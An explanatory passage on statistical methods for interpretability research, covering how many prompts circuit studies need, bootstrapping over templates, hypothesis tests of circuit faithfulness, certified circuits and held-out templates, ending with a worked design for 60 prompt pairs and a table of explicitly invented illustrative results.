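Model-generated prompts are riskier when their errors share a source. Hu and colleagues used the same version of Qwen to write and review a newer set of 702 approved rewrites. If the model misunderstands what preserves meaning, that error could pass review every time. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) used two independent judge models instead, but still lists the lack of human labels as a limitation, since two models may make the same mistakes.

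The 707 approved rewrites came from only 250 questions, so Hu and colleagues resampled whole questions when estimating uncertainty. Qwen failed on only 15 of the 604 rewrites whose original questions it had answered correctly.

People can audit a sample of machine-made material, but the results apply more to the whole set than to any one item. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares concept labels from an automated pipeline with labels written by people. In a power simulation with clustered data, about 20 fully rated concepts were enough for power above 0.99. The researchers caution that this supports the overall comparison but does not certify every concept.

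*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses 1,400 pairs of whole answers per model, 200 in each of seven subject areas, and holds out another 350 prompts. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so differences in topic largely cancel out, but a consistent difference in length would remain.

### AI agents that vary the prompts

An AI agent can write new contrasts during an experiment. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts from the circuit's task, and asked it to explain what each component does. The agent could inspect attention, patch activations and write its own prompts. It used these tools about 14 times per component, over four or five rounds.

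The agent started with the usual indirect-object sentences, then tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head's role extends beyond sentences about giving. It also tested whether the head depends on human names, using a sentence in which a company sends a proposal to a client. These prompts cover more cases, but they aren't very pure. The company sentence changes the participants, the verb and the setting together, so if the head behaved differently, the agent would need more prompts to find out why.

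The researchers compared the agent with a simpler system that received a fixed batch of results and could not write prompts. Across six tasks, the two matched the published explanations about equally well. This result is weak evidence against varied prompts, because the score measures agreement with descriptions that people based on the original prompts, so an agent that correctly discovered an exception would not score higher for it. Claude had also memorised the indirect-object circuit, including which heads belong to it.

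### Natural text and looser matches

Haklay and colleagues used natural text to settle a disagreement between the agent's results and a published label. The label described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. If the examples are treated as independent, the 95% interval is 34% to 50%, which is precise enough to show that the label is a poor general description. It may still be accurate on some narrower set of prompts.

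The researchers didn't need matched pairs because they only had to observe where the head attends. Explaining *why* it attends there would require an intervention, and interventions on natural text have the disadvantages that led researchers to use templates.

Two informal studies on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, used texts matched in meaning but not word for word. *A peek inside the black box* suggested that the most specialised sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small respond to a text's form more than its meaning, but described this as "not rigorously quantified". *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* measured this using 688 texts in 241 matched sets, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". Specialised features for different forms of the same topic overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of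 0.15 in GPT-2 small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B.

The author is moderately confident in the method and acknowledges that the translated phrases don't match exactly. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since the 688 texts yield only 19 comparisons between forms. In the same series, GPT-2 small got all the original maths prompts wrong and Gemma got them all right, so neither model's results could show whether a feature's activation predicts success. The author therefore added harder prompts for Gemma.

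### One prompt or an average over many?

Researchers who study a single prompt often want to show that a mechanism exists. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, suit this aim because each one traces the features that lead a model to a particular output on a particular prompt. The resulting case study has no sampling error to reduce, because its claim covers only that prompt. But if that prompt is a stray, the study gives no evidence for the mechanism, whereas a population estimate can tolerate one stray in five by using 91 prompts instead of 50.

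*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, cautions that a computation found through an existence proof may be one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. Researchers can therefore conclude that the model sometimes uses that computation, but not that it always does or that nothing else contributes.

To estimate an effect across a population of prompts, researchers must decide which prompts to include. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, re-examines an intervention that improved Gemma-2-2B's sentiment classification. The gain was 37 percentage points with one template and 3 with another, mostly because the model already did well with the second. The average gain over the four templates tested was 15 points, but only one template had a gain close to that. As with circuits that differ between templates, the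 average is informative only if somebody cares about that particular mixture of wordings.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) began with a case study and then moved towards a population estimate. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, which forces each neuron to specialise. They first traced the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" with 98% probability. With all other neurons set to zero, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of that probability. These included some that respond to hunger and some that promote "eat".

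To check whether this prompt was exceptional, the researchers traced 15 more. Fourteen of these also reached the 95% mark within the limit of 50 neurons, and the median for all prompts that reached it was 12 neurons. They also removed each circuit from the otherwise intact model and measured how much of the original probability remained. A low figure means the model depends on those neurons.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed to reach 95% | Probability remaining without them |
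|---|---|---|
| eat (the first prompt) | 11 | 20% |
| table | 19 | 1% |
| door | 49 | 2% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% |
| paper | Over 50 | Not applicable |

The "eat" circuit from the first prompt was typical in size, but it somewhat overstated how much the model relies on such circuits. For six of the 15 circuits that reached the mark, more than 20% of the probability remained after removal. For "mirror", three neurons could produce the prediction, yet removing them had little effect. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways, which the "eat" circuit alone gave no reason to suspect.

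Fourteen successes out of 15 give a 95% interval of about 70% to 99% if the prompts are a random sample, which they are not obviously. The researchers chose prompts that were in the style of the training stories and on which the model gave its predicted word a probability of at least 80%, so the 16 prompts represent only the model's confident predictions. On ordinary held-out stories, the model's average loss of 1.466 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of only 23% for the actual next word.

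The researchers also found a separate circuit for each prompt. The comparison supports the claim that small circuits are common for confident predictions in this model, but it does not test whether the neurons behind "eat" would have the same effect in another sentence about a hungry character. To test that, the researchers would have to examine the same 11 neurons on a different prompt.

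## How can a study with few prompts test its own findings?

Most checks on a circuit require more computation but no new prompts. Researchers can rerun the search on altered versions of their prompt set, or compare the circuit with random ones. But to test it on unfamiliar wordings, they have to write extra prompts or leave some out of the search.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit study report a bootstrap. Researchers resample the prompt pairs at least 100 times, keeping each clean prompt with its corrupted partner, and rerun the whole circuit search on each resample with the same settings. They then report the mean Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

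Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8. Below that, they want researchers to state caveats about the circuit's structure. The circuits in their own bootstrap averaged 0.561.

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. In a small circuit, fewer edges can be replaced before the index falls below the threshold. Replacing 11 edges of a 100-edge circuit keeps the index at 0.80, but replacing one edge of a seven-edge circuit lowers it below the threshold.

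The coefficient of variation can mislead when reported without the mean error. If the disagreement rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across resamples, a circuit that disagrees with the full model on 75% of prompts has a coefficient of only 0.013, while a far better circuit that disagrees on 2% has a coefficient of 0.5.

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when a core of important edges appears in most resamples. Listing how often each edge appears would reveal that core. Circuits with different edges may also do the same job, as Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words. Researchers can check this with little extra work by testing each resample's circuit on the roughly 37% of prompts that the resample omits.

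If the search averages edge scores over prompts, researchers can calculate each prompt's scores once and reuse them in every resample. They have to rerun ACDC for each resample, because whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed.

Some studies use a smaller version of this check. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search for the animacy circuit on three random draws of the discovery prompts, and the resulting circuits overlapped with Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. Three draws allow only three pairwise comparisons. All the prompts also followed one template, so the result shows stability across nouns and verbs but not across sentence frames.

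### Resampling whole templates

Resampling individual prompts simulates filling the same templates with new words. To make a claim about other sentence frames, researchers need to simulate writing new templates, so they should draw whole templates with replacement and keep all the prompts from each one together.

Suppose a set has six templates with ten pairs each, an edge's effects have a standard deviation of s, and effects within a template have a correlation of 0.5. Resampling individual pairs gives a standard error for the edge's average score of about

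s/√60 ≈ 0.13 · s.

For a claim about other templates, the standard error should be

√(0.5s²/6 + 0.5s²/60) ≈ 0.30 · s.

The ordinary bootstrap makes the score look more than twice as precise as it is, so the circuit will look too stable.

The same problem arises whenever one prompt produces several measurements. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's suggestion affects a model's reasoning about ethical disputes. They evaluated each prompt with and without the suggestion, using two fixed responses and mapping in both directions, which produced four related records. They computed confidence intervals for their patching results by resampling the source prompts 1,000 times.

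Resampling templates works poorly when there are few of them. A resample of six templates contains about four distinct templates on average. With a single template, every resample is identical to the original set, so the mean Jaccard index is 1 whatever the model does.

A low index can also result from differences between templates rather than a shortage of prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for two groups of subject–verb agreement templates in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. Resampling such templates would produce different circuits depending on which group supplied most of the prompts. Researchers can check for this by also bootstrapping within each template. If each template's circuit is stable but circuits from different templates overlap little, more prompts of the same kind will not make the circuits converge.

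### Three tests for a finished circuit

A search can return the same inadequate circuit every time, so researchers also need to test the circuit itself. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposed three tests based on what an ideal circuit should do.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | The circuit and the model perform differently |
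| Independence | The model's scores with the circuit removed are unrelated to its normal scores | Other parts of the model still carry information relevant to the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the scores more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time | The edge is unnecessary |

In all three tests, the circuit passes if the researchers do *not* reject the null hypothesis.

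The equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the model. It ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest can pass.

The independence test measures how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, using a statistic that can also detect nonlinear relationships. It then shuffles the full model's scores among the prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that show a stronger dependence than the real data.

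The minimality test requires examples of irrelevant edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the scores change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get a reference distribution, then compare it with the change from removing each of the circuit's original edges, using a Bonferroni correction.

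The tests covered six circuits. Two came from programs compiled into transformers, so the correct circuit was known. Another, the induction circuit, came from a small transformer with two attention layers and continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
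| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Same performance by design |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues count it as minimal in the main text, but they write in an appendix that only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differed significantly from the reference edges. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits failed the test, and Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the first and about a fifth from the second with little effect on faithfulness.

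### Why small samples make a pass easy

With few prompts, a circuit can pass the equivalence test only because the test lacks the power to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a circuit scores higher than the model on 24% of all possible prompts, the rate Shi and colleagues found for the indirect-object circuit in their sample. This is well outside the permitted range of 40% to 60%. The table shows how often such a circuit would still pass at the 5% level.

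| Independent prompts | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 73% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 30% |
| 100 | 4% |

It is safer to require positive evidence of equivalence, for instance that the whole 95% confidence interval lies between 40% and 60%. This takes about 97 independent prompts even if the circuit scores higher on exactly half of them. A smaller study can report the interval but can't establish equivalence by this standard.

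The independence test has the same weakness. The induction data contain 40 sequences, and the circuit passed with a p-value of 0.669. For comparison, an ordinary correlation test on 40 independent observations has 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.43. The circuit could have passed even if the rest of the model retained a fair amount of relevant information. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences.

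In the minimality test, a small set can also cause a false rejection. If an edge matters on only 5% of prompts, a random set of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, in which case the edge will look unnecessary.

### Comparing the circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues also test whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. This test suits small studies better because researchers have to reject the null hypothesis to claim success, so low power makes a circuit less likely to pass. With 100 random circuits, the circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level. If it beats every one, 29 random circuits are enough.

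Researchers can compare a discovered circuit with more random circuits without writing new prompts, but a small prompt set still limits how precisely they can measure each circuit's faithfulness. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than those containing 30%. In the animacy study, at the size where the discovered circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, random circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful.

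Im and colleagues used a similar control for activation patching. They patched the tokens they thought carried the user's suggestion, then patched the same number of random tokens. Patching the tokens they had picked recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the change in the model's output as patching the random ones.

Like the random-network baselines for probes, these comparisons are easy to pass. A circuit can beat every random one and still contain many unnecessary edges, as the indirect-object circuit does. The comparison can also give odd results when researchers remove circuits instead of isolating them. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to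 judge its quality.

### Deleting prompts and taking a vote

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses instability to decide which components belong in a circuit. The method works with any search that returns a list of components, such as edges or neurons.

1. Delete each example from the prompt set independently with probability p_del, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
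3. Include a component if it is reliably present in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is reliably absent from more than τ.
4. Abstain on the remaining components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

A separate batch of runs determines which decision to test for each component, and a Bonferroni correction covers all the components. With the paper's settings, the chance of any wrong certification is at most 0.1%.

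The method comes with a guarantee about edits to the prompt set, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one example. An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the random deletion. The chance that all of r edited examples are deleted is p_del^r, so r edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 0.5.

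Solving for r and rounding down gives

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, this is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so r = 5. The guarantee covers any five edits, but each run uses only about 10% of the examples.

| Deletion probability | Examples left out of 100, on average | Edits covered if τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 59 |

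The theorem in *Certified Circuits* is slightly stronger than its proof supports. Under the theorem, a certified component keeps the same status after the edits, but the proof establishes only that it keeps its majority. Suppose an edge appears in every run, and a newly inserted prompt removes it whenever that prompt survives deletion. With p_del = 0.9, the edge's share falls to 90%, which is still a large majority but below the 95% threshold, so a new analysis would abstain on the edge.

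### What certification gained

The table compares ordinary and certified circuits, each at the size where it was most accurate. The prompts with distractions add text between the introduction of the two people and the final clause. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify.

| Model and test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Components kept, ordinary | Components kept, certified |
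|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object with distractions | 99% | 100% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-2 small, harder indirect object with distractions | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

On a vision transformer, the two methods' highest accuracies differed by at most about 2 percentage points. Part of the gain on ResNet came from repeating the search, since a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs also beat the ordinary circuits. The stricter threshold improved accuracy further.

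The vision results are weak evidence that certified circuits explain the model better. Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full ResNet only 7%, so the circuits were not reproducing the model's behaviour.

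The GPT-2 results are more relevant to prompt sets, but the comparison is biased towards certification because the researchers tried nine combinations of τ and p_del and reported the best for each task and type of test prompt. They also used very high deletion rates. Each task had 100 prompts for discovery, so p_del = 0.99 left one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. The published algorithm has no special step for an empty set. Unless the software always kept at least one prompt, an edge could get more than 90% of the votes only if the search also selected it in many of the runs with no prompts.

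With a small set, the guarantee can usefully cover fewer edits. With 50 images per class, accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers sought guarantees against 11 or 59 edits, but recovered with 1,000 images.

A guarantee against five edits to the prompt set does not cover a new template, because rewriting 100 prompts that way takes 100 edits. The guarantee also covers only which components the search selects, not how well they perform on the rewritten prompts.

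### Holding out whole templates

To test performance on new wordings, researchers have to keep some wordings out of the search. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the indirect-object task. They tested whether features could be used to change a model's representation of a name or its position. They split their 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places evenly between training and test data. They also used two of their three templates for training and the third for testing, so each test prompt had a new template filled with new names, objects and places.

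This split can expose a method that has only memorised names or the wording of two sentences. But a single held-out template is only one observation about new templates, however many names fill it. The three frames are also similar, since all begin with "Then" and two people joined by "and". If performance drops, the split can't show whether the frame, the names or the objects caused it. A study could separate these causes by testing old frames with new words, then new frames with old words.

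In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues searched Pythia-1B for components involved in subject-verb agreement. They used 400 minimal pairs with one grammatical structure, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They then tested the components on 192 new pairs with that structure, on sentences with two types of relative clause, on sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and on text from Wikipedia. A circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head carried over to the other structures and to the Wikipedia text.

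Trying the components on other sentence structures is a stronger test of coverage than changing a few words in a familiar frame, because those structures played no part in choosing the components. The test wasn't completely separate, though. Yao and colleagues measured whether a component was necessary by replacing its activation with an average, and for the other structures they calculated that average from the test sentences themselves, so the ablation was adjusted to the new structures.

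Held-out templates can reveal failures only on the kinds of wording that the researchers thought to include. Having few templates also limits the conclusion. If a circuit works on all of ten independently chosen templates, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across similar templates is still 26%.

### A plan for 60 prompt pairs

Suppose a researcher can write 60 prompt pairs by hand. One reasonable design uses 30 sentence frames with two pairs each. If effects within a frame have a correlation of 0.5, this design is equivalent to 40 independent pairs, while six frames with ten pairs each are equivalent to only about 11. Using 60 different frames would be more efficient, but the researcher could not separate variation between frames from variation within them.

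1. Before running the model, choose the behaviour, the type of corruption, the score, the ablation method and the number of edges. Put 20 frames in a discovery set and 10 in a test set, with different names and objects. Both sets should include every important variation, such as both name orders.
2. Run the model on all 40 discovery pairs and report how many it gets right. If the search uses only those, say so and limit the claim to them.
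3. Find the circuit, using only the discovery pairs to adjust any settings.
4. Draw 20 discovery frames with replacement, keeping both pairs from each, and repeat the search. Do this at least 100 times. Report the mean Jaccard index, how often each edge appears, and the mean and variation of the circuit error. A typical resample omits about seven frames, which can serve as a preliminary test of other wordings.
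5. Compare the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits of the same size.
6. Run the final circuit once on the 10 test frames and report the result for each frame.

The researcher could add certification by treating each frame as one example and deleting whole frames. With p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, each run would keep about eight of the 20 discovery frames, and the guarantee would hold if any one frame were replaced. Extending the guarantee to five replacements would leave only two frames per run, which is probably too few for a useful search.

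The results below are invented, for a circuit of 50 edges.

| Check | Result | What the researcher can report |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over frames | Mean Jaccard index 0.68; 30 edges appear in at least 90 of 100 resamples | The full list is unstable, but these 30 edges recur |
| Random circuits | More faithful than 99 of 100 | The circuit's faithfulness is unlikely to be due to its size alone |
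| Agreement with the model on test frames | Both pairs correct in 8 of 10 frames | An estimated 80% of similar frames, with a 95% interval of 49% to 94% |
| Equivalence on test pairs | Circuit scores higher on 10 of 20 | Not established, since the interval is about 30% to 70% even if the pairs are independent |

The researcher should publish the two frames on which the circuit failed, along with the outputs of the model and the circuit. Those failures may suggest a missing edge, and adding it may well improve the circuit. But the ten frames would then have helped to choose the circuit, so testing the improved version would require new frames.
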